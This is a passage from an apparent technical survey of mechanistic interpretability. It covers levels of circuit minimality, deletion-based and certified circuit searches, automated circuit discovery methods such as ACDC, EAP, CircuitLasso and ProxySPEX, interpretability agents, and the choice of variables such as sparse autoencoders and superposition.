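If the smallest circuit is too hard to find, we can instead look for one that is hard to shrink. Adolfi and colleagues proposed a relaxation of this kind, and Hadad and colleagues extended it to four levels of minimality. The weaker levels need far fewer checks, but they allow circuits much larger than necessary.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the levels with a small network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can be 0 or 1, and six components:

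$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=x_2\oplus x_2=0.$$

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network outputs the XOR of all six components. Equal values cancel, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is always x₂. We call a subset of the components a faithful circuit if the XOR of its members equals x₂ on all four possible inputs.

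| Level | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example | Circuits that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Deleting at least one of its components breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Deleting any one component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Deleting any group of components breaks it | {v₂, v₄} | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | {v₁} | 1 |

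Of the network's 64 subsets, 16 are faithful, and all 16 are quasi-minimal, so this level rules out none of them, not even the full network. The five-component example also meets the next level, since deleting any one of its components changes the output. The full network doesn't, because deleting v₆ doesn't change the output.

A locally minimal circuit can still contain unnecessary components that cancel each other. In {v₁, v₂, v₃}, v₂ and v₃ cancel, so deleting either one alone makes the circuit unfaithful, but deleting both leaves {v₁}, which is faithful. Subset minimality rules this out, but a subset-minimal circuit can still be larger than necessary. For example, no proper subset of {v₂, v₄} is faithful, yet it has twice as many components as {v₁}.

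### Searching by deletion

A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit. We put the components in some order and delete them from the front. The circuit is faithful before any deletions and unfaithful once every component is gone, so at some point a single deletion must break it. We test the halfway point, keep the half of the range that starts faithful and ends unfaithful, and repeat. The search returns a faithful circuit and a breaking point, which is a component whose deletion makes that circuit unfaithful.

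The result depends on the order of deletion. If we start from v₆ and work down, the first test deletes v₆, v₅ and v₄ and leaves {v₁, v₂, v₃}, which is faithful. The second test also deletes v₃, which breaks the circuit, so the search returns {v₁, v₂, v₃} with v₃ as the breaking point. If we start from v₁ instead, both tests fail and the search returns the whole network, with v₁ as the breaking point. Adolfi and colleagues suggest choosing the order with a heuristic, perhaps one based on gradients, to make small circuits more likely. They also give a version for patching, which finds a set of activations to patch and one activation in the set that we can't leave out.

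Greedy deletion goes through the components one at a time and deletes each one if the circuit stays faithful without it. A single pass may not be enough for local minimality, because a later deletion can make an earlier component unnecessary. Exhaustive deletion repeats the pass until a pass deletes nothing, which guarantees a locally minimal circuit.

For n components, binary search needs about log₂ n checks of faithfulness, greedy deletion needs n, and exhaustive deletion needs at most n(n + 1)/2. For the 156-component language model from earlier, that is 8, 156 and at most 12,246 checks. If the circuit only has to work on one known input, each check is a single run of the model, so all three methods are fast. If it has to work on every input, it is an open question whether even a quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find.

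More checks don't always give a smaller circuit. In the XOR network, greedy and exhaustive deletion both remove v₆ and then get stuck with five components, whatever the deletion order. Binary search can do better because it deletes several components at once, which may remove both members of a cancelling pair. Hadad and colleagues show that deletion can get stuck in the same way in ReLU networks. Their example outputs x plus any number of pairs of the form relu(x) − relu(x). With 50 pairs, greedy deletion keeps all 101 hidden units, although one would be enough.

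ACDC, a well-known program for finding circuits in language models, also deletes one piece at a time. Adolfi and colleagues therefore consider it well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones reliably.

### When adding components does no harm

Greedy deletion gets stuck on the XOR network because adding a component can break a faithful circuit. For example, {v₁} is faithful but {v₁, v₂} is not. A definition of faithfulness is monotonic if every circuit containing a faithful circuit is also faithful.

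With a monotonic definition, a single greedy pass always returns a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit had a component c that was missing from some smaller faithful circuit inside it. When the search considered deleting c, its current circuit included the whole final circuit, so deleting c would have left the smaller circuit intact. By monotonicity, the current circuit would have stayed faithful without c, and the search would have deleted c.

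Hadad and colleagues look for a definition of faithfulness with this property. They require the circuit to match the network on every input in some region Z while the components outside the circuit take any values that inputs from a region Z′ can produce. Z′ must contain Z. A component added to the circuit computes its own value instead of receiving a patched one. If the patches we have already tested include that value in combination with the other patched values, the larger circuit is also faithful.

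To make sure that they do, the theorem also requires closure under concatenation. If one input in Z′ gives certain values to some components, and another input gives certain values to others, then a single input in Z′ must produce all these values together.

This condition is very strong. In the earlier example of a network that computes the quarter from the month, some inputs give February and others give the fourth quarter, but none gives both. More generally, the activations in one layer determine those in the next, so we can't freely combine activations from the two layers unless the later ones are constant throughout the region. Greedy deletion may still find subset-minimal circuits in ordinary networks, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

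### From blocking sets to the smallest circuit

Monotonicity also gives a way to search for the smallest circuit. A blocking set, also called a necessary circuit, shares at least one component with every faithful circuit. If faithfulness is monotonic, we can test for a blocking set by deleting it from the full network and checking that the rest is no longer faithful.

A circuit is faithful exactly when it contains at least one member of every blocking set. A circuit that contains no member of some blocking set is unfaithful by definition. Conversely, if a circuit is unfaithful, the components outside it form a blocking set, and the circuit contains none of them. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore a minimum hitting set, the smallest set that includes a member of every blocking set.

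Suppose a behaviour needs component a and at least one of b and c, while a fourth component, d, does nothing. The algorithm first tests single components and finds one blocking set, {a}. The minimum hitting set is {a}, which isn't faithful, so we know only that every faithful circuit has at least one component. The algorithm then tests pairs and finds {b, c}. The smallest sets that hit both blocking sets are {a, b} and {a, c}. Either one passes the faithfulness check, so either is a smallest circuit.

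Stopping the search early still gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit, because the minimum hitting set for the blocking sets found so far is never larger than that circuit. If greedy deletion has found a circuit whose size equals this bound, no smaller one exists. Finding a minimum hitting set is NP-hard, but modern solvers are often fast. Testing all the candidate blocking sets usually takes longer, because their number grows quickly with their size.

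### Certifying a whole region

To prove that a circuit stays within the tolerance δ throughout a region, Hadad and colleagues use a verification program called α,β-CROWN, which computes bounds on each neuron's value from the bounds on its inputs. For example, the difference between the two outputs might be relu(x) − 0.5x, with x between −1 and 1. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between −0.5 and 0.5, so a crude upper bound on the difference is 1.5. This bound is too pessimistic because it treats the terms as independent. Treating positive and negative x separately gives a difference of 0.5x when x is positive and −0.5x when x is negative, so it never exceeds 0.5.

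α,β-CROWN starts with tighter bounds than these, but it also splits cases when the bounds aren't good enough. Each further neuron that it has to split can double the number of cases, and verifying a ReLU network exactly is NP-hard. Greedy deletion therefore needs only a modest number of checks, but each of them could take exponential time. The researchers gave each check 45 seconds in most experiments. If the program runs out of time, the result is unknown rather than a proof that the circuit fails.

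To certify a circuit over a range of patched values, the method runs the circuit on a fixed input and the full network on a second input that can vary. Components outside the circuit copy their activations from the full network. The program then tries to prove that, for every choice of the second input, the circuit's output stays within δ of the network's output on the fixed input. Adding a third copy of the network lets the input and the patched values vary at the same time.

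### Results on small vision models

Hadad and colleagues tested four networks, one each for recognising handwritten digits (MNIST), classifying photographs (CIFAR-10), recognising traffic signs (GTSRB) and helping to steer a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The components were neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the others. The researchers ran greedy deletion about 100 times on each network, using three images each time. One version checked faithfulness only on those images, and the other required a proof of faithfulness under all small changes to them.

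| Network | Components | Average size, checked on samples | Share that stay faithful in the region | Average size, certified | Average time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Checking circuits on samples took less than a second, but most of the circuits found this way failed somewhere in the region. The certified circuits are faithful throughout the region by construction, and on average they had at most about three more components.

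For patched values, only 33% to 63% of the circuits found by setting the other activations to zero or to their average stayed faithful throughout the region. These percentages exclude cases where the verifier ran out of time, which were 31% of CIFAR-10 cases. The certified circuits were about the same size as the others, and for MNIST they were smaller, with 17 neurons instead of 19 or 20. The CIFAR-10 circuits kept about 65 of the 72 filters, so they simplified the network very little.

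A guarantee over a wider region can leave nearly the whole network in the circuit. For MNIST, the table's results allow each input value to change by 0.01. At 0.05, the certified circuits grew to an average of 29 of the 34 neurons, and none of the circuits checked on samples stayed faithful.

The low percentages in the table partly reflect a strict definition of a match. The main experiments required the circuit's score for the correct digit to stay close to the full network's. When the circuit only had to keep the correct digit ahead of the runner-up by half the original margin, 73% of the circuits checked on samples stayed faithful. The sample-checked circuits then averaged five neurons, and the certified circuits averaged twelve.

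The researchers also searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons in the MNIST network, using one image at a time. There are 6,579 such sets, so they ran the checks in parallel on 14 processors. In some cases greedy deletion matched the lower bound, and in others the hitting set itself passed the check. These circuits are the smallest possible if faithfulness is monotonic here, which the theorem does not guarantee. Binary search was the fastest method but gave larger circuits. In one case it returned an empty circuit because the tolerance was loose enough for the condition to hold with no components.

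### What a user can conclude

The components of a quasi-minimal circuit are enough to produce the output on a given input, and one known component, the breaking point, is essential to the circuit. The other components may do nothing, and the full network may not need the breaking point. In the earlier network where neurons a and b both copy the input, a is the breaking point of the circuit {a}, but the full network doesn't need it.

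A certified circuit supports a stronger claim, one that covers every input in a region. For the circuits in the table, that region contains only images almost identical to the three the researchers chose. The certificate does not cover other images of the same digit, and a different circuit might pass the same check.

### The distance to language models

The networks in these experiments had at most 72 components. Certifying a CIFAR-10 circuit took about 41 seconds per filter. At that rate, one pass over the 11,298 links of the earlier language model would take more than five days, and checks on a network of that size would be much harder. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that methods based on verification or proof still work only on small models because they are difficult to scale to modern transformers. For example, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*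 (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but had to rebuild part of the model first. The circuit decides whether a quotation should end with a single or double quotation mark. Encoding the original circuit for a verifier was intractable, largely because attention multiplies variables together. Somani therefore removed the model's normalisation steps, replaced an attention head with a short rule-based program, and adjusted that head's outputs. The resulting circuit has three links and gives the right answer on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. It is locally minimal, since deleting any link causes errors.

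This proof covers only the rebuilt model on those prompts. Even there, the circuit is not the only way to reach the answer. Before the replacement, removing both of the attention heads that Somani had first selected still left 1,256 of the 1,280 decisions correct.

Somani also tried to extract a circuit for closing brackets without rebuilding the model. The first two circuits, selected using hundreds of prompts, failed on 9 and 1 of 256 new prompts. A third circuit was correct on all 512 of its new prompts, but it included all 144 of the model's attention heads.

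Another kind of guarantee is already practical for GPT-2. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, certify that a circuit would stay the same if someone slightly changed the examples used to find it. They run an existing search method on many random subsets of the examples and keep only the components that it selects almost every time. If each subset leaves out any given example with probability p, and a component must appear in more than a fraction τ of the circuits, the result holds for up to

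$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

additions, removals or substitutions, with a chosen level of statistical confidence. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, that is four changes.

This works on larger models because it only requires running the search repeatedly, not proving anything about the network's computation. On GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer links than the uncertified ones, with equal or better accuracy. But the certificate covers only the choice of components, so a search method that makes the same mistake on every subset would produce a stable but unfaithful circuit.

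## Automated circuit discovery in language models

Because certification doesn't yet scale to ordinary language models, researchers use heuristics to search for circuits in them. Many of these heuristics resemble methods for learning Bayesian networks from data, and none is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit.

GPT-2 small, the usual test model, has the same 156 components as the language model in the earlier example. Circuit searches often treat each attention head's query, key and value inputs separately, which raises the number of edges from 11,298 to about 32,000.

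### Deleting edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC. The user supplies prompts that produce a behaviour, corrupted versions of them that don't, and a threshold τ. The program then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and record the value that each edge carries.
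2. Start with the full graph and go through the components from the output back to the input.
3. For each edge into the current component, replace its value with the corrupted one and run the model.
4. Delete the edge for good if the replacement moves the predictions away from the original ones by less than τ.

ACDC measures this movement with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical.

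The PC algorithm also starts with every edge and deletes those that fail a test. But PC may have to condition on many different sets of variables before it can keep an edge, while ACDC tests each edge at most once. This is possible because the direction of every edge is already known and ACDC intervenes on each edge directly. However, the result of each test depends on which edges ACDC has already deleted. In the earlier example, where neurons a and b are each sufficient, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and keeps the other.

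Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, ran ACDC on ten behaviours of GPT-2 small, and each behaviour took between 3,401 and 19,940 runs of the model. These counts are lower than the number of edges because a component that has lost all its outgoing edges can't affect the output, so its incoming edges don't need testing.

Each deletion may reduce accuracy slightly, and these losses can add up over thousands of deletions. Khadka scored each circuit from 0, for a circuit with no edges, to 1, for one whose predictions match the model's exactly. ACDC found a circuit that scored at least 0.9 for nine behaviours, but its best circuit for naming a country's capital, across three thresholds, scored only 0.72.

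ACDC can closely match what people find by hand. An earlier manual study had worked out how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC selected 68 edges for this behaviour, all of which the manual study had also found. But the results depend on the settings. On two tiny transformers with known circuits, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros but did poorly when it used corrupted activations.

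### Estimating every edge at once

Attribution patching avoids running the model separately for each edge. If an edge carries the value $e$ and $L$ is a score for the behaviour, then

$$\text{effect of patching}\approx(e_{\text{corrupted}}-e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}.$$

The formula assumes that the score keeps changing at the rate it has at the clean value. One run on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt give the values of all the edges, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Each pair of prompts therefore needs three passes, however many edges the model has. Syed, Rager and Conmy used this estimate in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) to build edge attribution patching (EAP), which keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects.

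The estimates are rough. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects and were about twice as large on average. Even so, EAP matched circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. A method that ranks edges only needs to put the important ones near the top. Syed and colleagues got better results still on the documentation task by using EAP to discard most of the graph and then running ACDC on the rest.

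A gradient can also be zero at the clean value even though the edge matters. In the example with two sufficient components, let the output be

$$1-\text{relu}(1-a-b),$$

where a and b are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. A small change to either leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero and EAP discards both components.

A later version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted input and the clean one. In the example, a and b rise together from 0 to 1. The output increases until both reach ½ and then stays at 1, so the average gradient for each is ½, and EAP-IG gives both components a substantial score. EAP-IG takes a few times as many passes as EAP, but the number of passes still doesn't grow with the number of edges.

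### Learning a mask

Mask learning gives each edge an adjustable number m between 0 and 1 and passes on a mixture of its two values:

$$m\,e_{\text{clean}}+(1-m)\,e_{\text{corrupted}}.$$

Gradient descent adjusts the numbers on all the edges together to keep the model's predictions close to the original, while a penalty pushes as many of the numbers as possible to 0. At the end, the program rounds each number to 0 or 1, and the edges with a 1 form the circuit. *IBCircuit* (2026) instead adds random noise to activations and looks for the smallest part of the model that still carries the information needed for the task.

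Like NOTEARS, mask learning can stop at a local optimum because its objective is not convex. Each step also needs a forward and a backward pass. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* notes that one such method has worked on a model with 13 billion parameters, but that masks become impractical for edges between features. Two layers with 32,768 features each have over a billion possible edges between them, and each edge needs its own mask value.

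All these methods start from scratch for each new behaviour. Khadka tried to avoid this by using reinforcement learning to train a single program to prune circuits for twelve behaviours. EAP-IG first narrows the graph to 3,000 edges. The program then chooses which edges to cut, step by step, and when to stop. The table compares how many edges each method needed to score at least 0.9.

| Behaviour | ACDC | Runs used by ACDC | EAP-IG | Trained program |
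|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 84 | 4,383 | 100 | 464 |
| Acronyms | 103 | 3,401 | 100 | 445 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 | 6,590 | 700 | 440 |
| Choosing the right name | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 7,682 | Not reached with 3,000 | 290 |

EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC on behaviours that depended on a few strong edges, but much worse on those spread over many edges. The trained program used about 2,500 runs per behaviour, after about 600,000 runs for training. It used about 40,000 extra runs to adapt to each behaviour it had not been trained on, namely acronyms, agreement and syllogisms.

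ACDC finds smaller circuits than the other methods do, so their circuits are often far from minimal. We don't know how far ACDC's own circuits are from the smallest possible ones.

### Regression on recorded activations

CircuitLasso, the regression method from earlier, doesn't patch anything. It runs the model on both the clean and the corrupted prompts, records the activations and averages them over the words of each prompt. If X contains these averages, with one row per component and one column per prompt, CircuitLasso finds the matrix A that minimises

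$$\|X-A^{\top}X\|^2+\lambda\sum_{i,j}|A_{ij}|.$$

The first term is the prediction error and the second is the penalty on the weights. Every weight from a later component to an earlier one is fixed at zero. This problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a poor solution, as it can in mask learning.

CircuitLasso records activations with one forward pass per prompt and needs no backward passes. The computation for its regression grows with the square of the number of places where we record activations, while the computation for EAP-IG depends mainly on model size and prompt length. CircuitLasso therefore saves the most computation over EAP-IG when we study a few places in a large model.

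The main test used InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. Its makers wrote short programs for tasks such as counting or sorting, compiled each program into a transformer, and then retrained the transformer so that its weights looked more natural but each component kept its role. On 16 of these networks and one that picks the right name in a sentence, the methods compared as follows:

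| Method | Average wrong edges | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds |
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear version | 2.84 | About 60 seconds |

CircuitLasso was three times as fast as EAP-IG and almost as accurate, but neither was very accurate. The 16 synthetic networks have only 53 true edges in total, or about 3.3 each. Counting both missed and spurious edges, CircuitLasso made 2.3 errors per network on average and EAP-IG made 2.2, so a program that always returned an empty graph would have made only about one more. Missed edges made up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors. It missed more than half of the true edges, and EAP-IG missed about half.

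CircuitLasso isn't guaranteed to find the true graph, even with unlimited data. The usual guarantees for this kind of regression require that the relationships be linear, that the noise in each variable be independent of its parents, and that no hidden variable affect two of the observed ones. A transformer breaks all three conditions because its components are nonlinear, have no noise, and receive information from parts of the network that the regression leaves out.

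The method's speed is most useful for features, which are too numerous for most other methods. *Scalable Circuit Learning* applied it to GPT-2 small with 8,551 sentences and 32,768 features per layer. Some links looked sensible, such as one in which a feature for words like "himself" persisted from layer 8 to layer 12. Another link ran from a feature for eating in layer 8 to one for hunger in layer 9. The order of the layers reflects the order of the network's computation, and the network may well infer hunger from a mention of food, even though people usually eat because they are hungry.

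A link from a hunger feature in layer 11 to a feature for "-self" words in layer 12 was probably spurious. The two concepts often occurred in the same sentences, so one helped to predict the other. The order of the layers can't rule out such a link. Testing it would require changing the hunger feature and checking whether the "-self" feature changes too.

The features were still useful for a practical task. A classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies had learned to rely on their gender. The researchers used regression weights to find the important features, picked out by hand those related to gender, and removed them. After retraining, the classifier reached 96.9% accuracy on balanced data with Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. A method based on patching reached 96.0% and took over eight times as long. The regression therefore found features that matter to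 the classifier, but it used only one layer, so the result doesn't test the links between layers.

### Attribution graphs

CircuitLasso usually produces one graph for a whole dataset, whereas an attribution graph describes how a model processes a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic build an attribution graph by replacing the model's multi-layer perceptrons with a substitute made of features. They also fix the attention patterns at their values on that prompt. The direct effect of one active feature on another is then linear, so they can calculate it from the weights and activations without a separate experiment for each edge. Finally, they remove the features and edges that contribute little to the output.

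This method makes good use of white-box access, because researchers don't need statistical tests to infer which features are linked. But the graph describes the substitute model, which only approximates the original, so the researchers check important links by changing features in the original model. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, the graph also doesn't show why the model attended to one word and not another.

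### Interactions between components

Methods that score components one at a time can go wrong when one component compensates for another. In the earlier example about Mary and John, GPT-2 small uses a group of attention heads that copy the right name. If we disable them, backup heads take over. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary patching gave the main heads a score of 0.14 and the backups 0.74, ranking them in the wrong order. When they also held some later heads at their original values to stop them from compensating, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

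We rarely know in advance which heads to hold fixed, and trying every combination would take exponentially many runs. SPEX, which Kang and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on most combinations being unimportant. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, explain the idea and give a faster version. Let f(S) be the model's score when we keep only the components in S. Any such function is a sum of parities:

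$$f(S)=\sum_T(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T).$$

The Fourier coefficient F(T) measures how much the score depends on whether S contains an odd or even number of the members of T. Suppose either of two heads is sufficient, so f is 0 if we remove both and 1 otherwise. The coefficients for the first head, the second head and the pair are then all −¼. Removing one head from the full model doesn't change f, but the coefficients reveal both heads and their interaction because they combine results from all four subsets of the two heads.

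With 100 components there are 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients, so SPEX assumes that only a few are large (sparsity) and that those few belong to small sets of components (low degree). A sparse Fourier transform can then find the large coefficients without checking every set. SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions among up to five of 100 components, although there are 75 million sets of five.

ProxySPEX needs only about a tenth as many runs, but it works best with a third assumption, hierarchy. If a group of components interacts strongly, smaller groups within it should usually matter too. The algorithm has three main steps:

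1. Run the model with many random sets of components removed.
2. Train gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard prediction method, to predict the score from the set.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest.

Butler and colleagues tested the assumptions on words and image patches. More than 80% of the subsets formed by removing one member from an important group were also important, and about 200 coefficients were enough to describe the model's response to an input. They then applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice history questions and three layers at a time. The model stayed more accurate when they pruned the heads ProxySPEX ranked least important than when they chose heads by a regression without interactions or used the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions between heads in the same layer mattered more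 in later layers.

A pure parity is sparse but not hierarchical. If the score depended only on whether we kept an odd or even number of five particular heads, no smaller group would have any effect on average, and the trees would have no useful first split. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that the trees do badly on functions without a hierarchy. Removing heads one at a time would easily find these five, because removing any of them always changes the parity. ProxySPEX may therefore miss a parity that single removals would find, although it can detect redundant heads that they miss.

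Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method, JuntaLearner, is a kind of mask learning that handles interactions between heads by patching whole sets of them. It draws random sets, patches each one, measures how much of the behaviour disappears, and adjusts the chance of drawing each head accordingly. The sets start large, so that a main head and its backup can be patched together, and then shrink to separate the important heads from the rest.

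The researchers tested JuntaLearner on five tasks in each of three models. One measure scored each circuit by how much of the behaviour disappeared when they patched it, giving more weight to small circuits. With one configuration per model, JuntaLearner scored 0.65 on average, while exact patching of one head at a time scored 0.64, so taking interactions into account made little difference on average for these tasks. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, JuntaLearner took about 15 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching, because the amount of computation it needs doesn't depend on the number of heads.

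The choice of measure can also change which method looks best. The researchers compared JuntaLearner with MAttr, a competing method, on twelve combinations of model and task from MIB, a public benchmark for circuit discovery. MAttr did better on a measure that rewards circuits for outperforming the full model. JuntaLearner did better on a measure that penalises any difference from the full model, scoring 9.1 out of a possible 12 to MAttr's 1.0.

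### Agents that test hypotheses

Even a correct circuit lists only components and edges, so someone still has to work out what each component does. Several groups have given this job to language-model agents, which can write code and run experiments. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses agents to find and explain single features. Other researchers give the agent a complete circuit.

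In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 components. For each component, the agent examines its activations, proposes a role, and designs a patching experiment that could disprove that role. If it does, the agent proposes another.

The best agent assigned 79% of components to the right one of five broad roles, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. Another agent described the overall task correctly for 83% of circuits. Detailed descriptions of individual components were less reliable, with a best average score of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually started with reasonable hypotheses, but then their test plans were incomplete or their code failed.

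These circuits have only about two components on average. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on six published circuits with 8 to 64 components. The agent made about 14 tool calls per component and often agreed with the human experts, but overall it did no better than the same model answering once from a fixed set of experimental results. The model also appeared to have memorised the published findings for at least one circuit, so agreement with experts doesn't prove that the agent worked out the answer from its experiments.

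The experts may sometimes have been wrong. An earlier study labelled one head in a small model as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, that token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

Stronger models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so current agents may do better. But the agents in both studies received the circuit in advance, so the results apply only to explaining circuits and leave open whether agents can overcome the difficulty of finding them.

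### Stability across prompts and methods

If a circuit explains how a model performs a task, it should stay roughly the same when we change the examples. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each number. For each type, he ranked the edges of Gemma-2-2B by how much removing each one changed the model's performance. No two types had the same ranking. If we group types whose rankings have a correlation of at least 0.6, there are about five groups, but at 0.4 there is only one. Whether the model has one addition circuit or several therefore depends on the correlation threshold we choose.

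The differences seem to be real. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different group from those with a longer second number, and in some cases swapping the two numbers changed the model's accuracy by more than 20%.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on six tasks, in five models. They first used attention heads and whole multi-layer perceptrons as components. With EAP-IG, 89% of a typical prompt's circuit consisted of components that appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task. But these components were not specific to the task, since removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them multi-layer perceptrons.

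Circuits made of single neurons had the opposite problem. Removing a task's own circuit did 29 points more damage than removing another task's circuit, but only 4% of a typical prompt's circuit also appeared in the circuits for at least half of the prompts.

Li and Subramani also compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different signal passed backwards through the network. For the same task and model, the two methods' circuits shared 23% of their combined components. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task.

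## Which variables to use, and how many graphs fit

The argument that automated interpretability inherits the hardness of structure learning assumes that explaining a neural network means finding a small dependency graph over its components. Whether such a graph exists depends on what we count as a component, and a poor choice can make every accurate graph large. A doctor who gives a structure learning algorithm data on smoking, cancer and X-rays has already chosen the variables, but someone who studies a neural network still has to choose them.

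Another assumption behind the premise is that an explanation must be a graph. Barez and colleagues mention studies from the 1990s that sorted a recurrent network's activations into a set of states and described the network as a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves from state to state as it reads its input. A graph may also explain too little. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) complain that many studies locate the components that affect a behaviour without working out what each one does. In one of their examples, researchers had found the layers of a language model that carry a fact, but changing those layers did not edit the fact as expected.

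### Tilted axes

Single neurons are the obvious variables, but they can make a simple computation look complicated. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that computes $x_1$ AND $x_2$ for two bits. Its two neurons store the bits in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees:

$$y_1=0.94\,x_1+0.34\,x_2,\qquad y_2=-0.34\,x_1+0.94\,x_2.$$

The network outputs 1 when $1.28\,y_1+0.60\,y_2=2$, which happens only if both bits are 1. Each neuron depends on both bits, so the graph needs all four links from bits to neurons. If we measure the activations along axes rotated to match, the coordinates are $x_1$ and $x_2$. The graph then needs only two links, although the network and its activations haven't changed. With 100 bits and a rotation that mixes all of them, the graph over neurons would have 10,000 links and the graph over rotated coordinates only 100.

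The choice of variables also affects experiments. Suppose we run the network on $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$ and want to change only the second bit. If we patch in the first neuron's value from a run where both bits are 1, we get the activations the network would have if the bits were 1.32 and 0.12. No actual input produces these activations, and the output stays at 0. If we instead patch in the second tilted coordinate from the same run, we get the activations for two 1s, and the output changes to 1.

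A rotation gives as many variables as there are neurons, but a network may represent more concepts than that. Two neurons can store three features as directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, a later neuron multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that feature's direction, adds the results and replaces a negative total with 0. When only the first feature is active, the three readings are 1, 0 and 0. When the first two are active together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well only if few features are active at once. Researchers call it superposition, and it would explain why one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

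Vilas and colleagues point out that researchers often choose between neurons and directions by following earlier studies rather than by considering the mechanism. The hardness proofs of Adolfi and colleagues, for instance, concern circuits of neurons. A network with no small circuit of neurons might still have a small graph over directions, but we would have to find the directions first.

### Feature dictionaries

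Sparse autoencoders try to find these directions automatically. For an activation vector $h$, a sparse autoencoder calculates a strength $f_i\ge 0$ for each feature and rebuilds $h$ from the features' directions $d_i$. In a common version, training minimises

$$\Big\|h-\sum_i f_i d_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i .$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second discourages using many features at once. The list of directions is called a dictionary. GPT-2 small has 768 activations at each position in a layer, and the dictionaries used with CircuitLasso had over 40 times as many features.

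A transcoder has a similar form, but it takes the input of a multi-layer perceptron and predicts the perceptron's output. Anthropic's attribution graphs use a version of the transcoder in place of the perceptrons.

With either method, the part of the activations that the features miss acts like a hidden variable. Suppose the dictionary has no feature for French text, but the missing part still encodes whether the text is French, and two later features depend on it. Those two features will tend to be active together, and the graph won't show why. C and F in the LEARN construction also share a hidden common cause. An interpretability researcher is better off than a doctor, because she can calculate the missing part by subtraction, add it to the graph as a node and patch it. But that node combines everything the dictionary failed to capture, so it explains very little.

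Finding a good dictionary can itself be hard. Natarajan proved in 1995 that finding the fewest directions that combine to give a particular vector is NP-hard even when we have the dictionary. Tillmann proved in 2015 that it is also NP-hard to find the dictionary that describes a dataset most sparsely, or even to come reasonably close.

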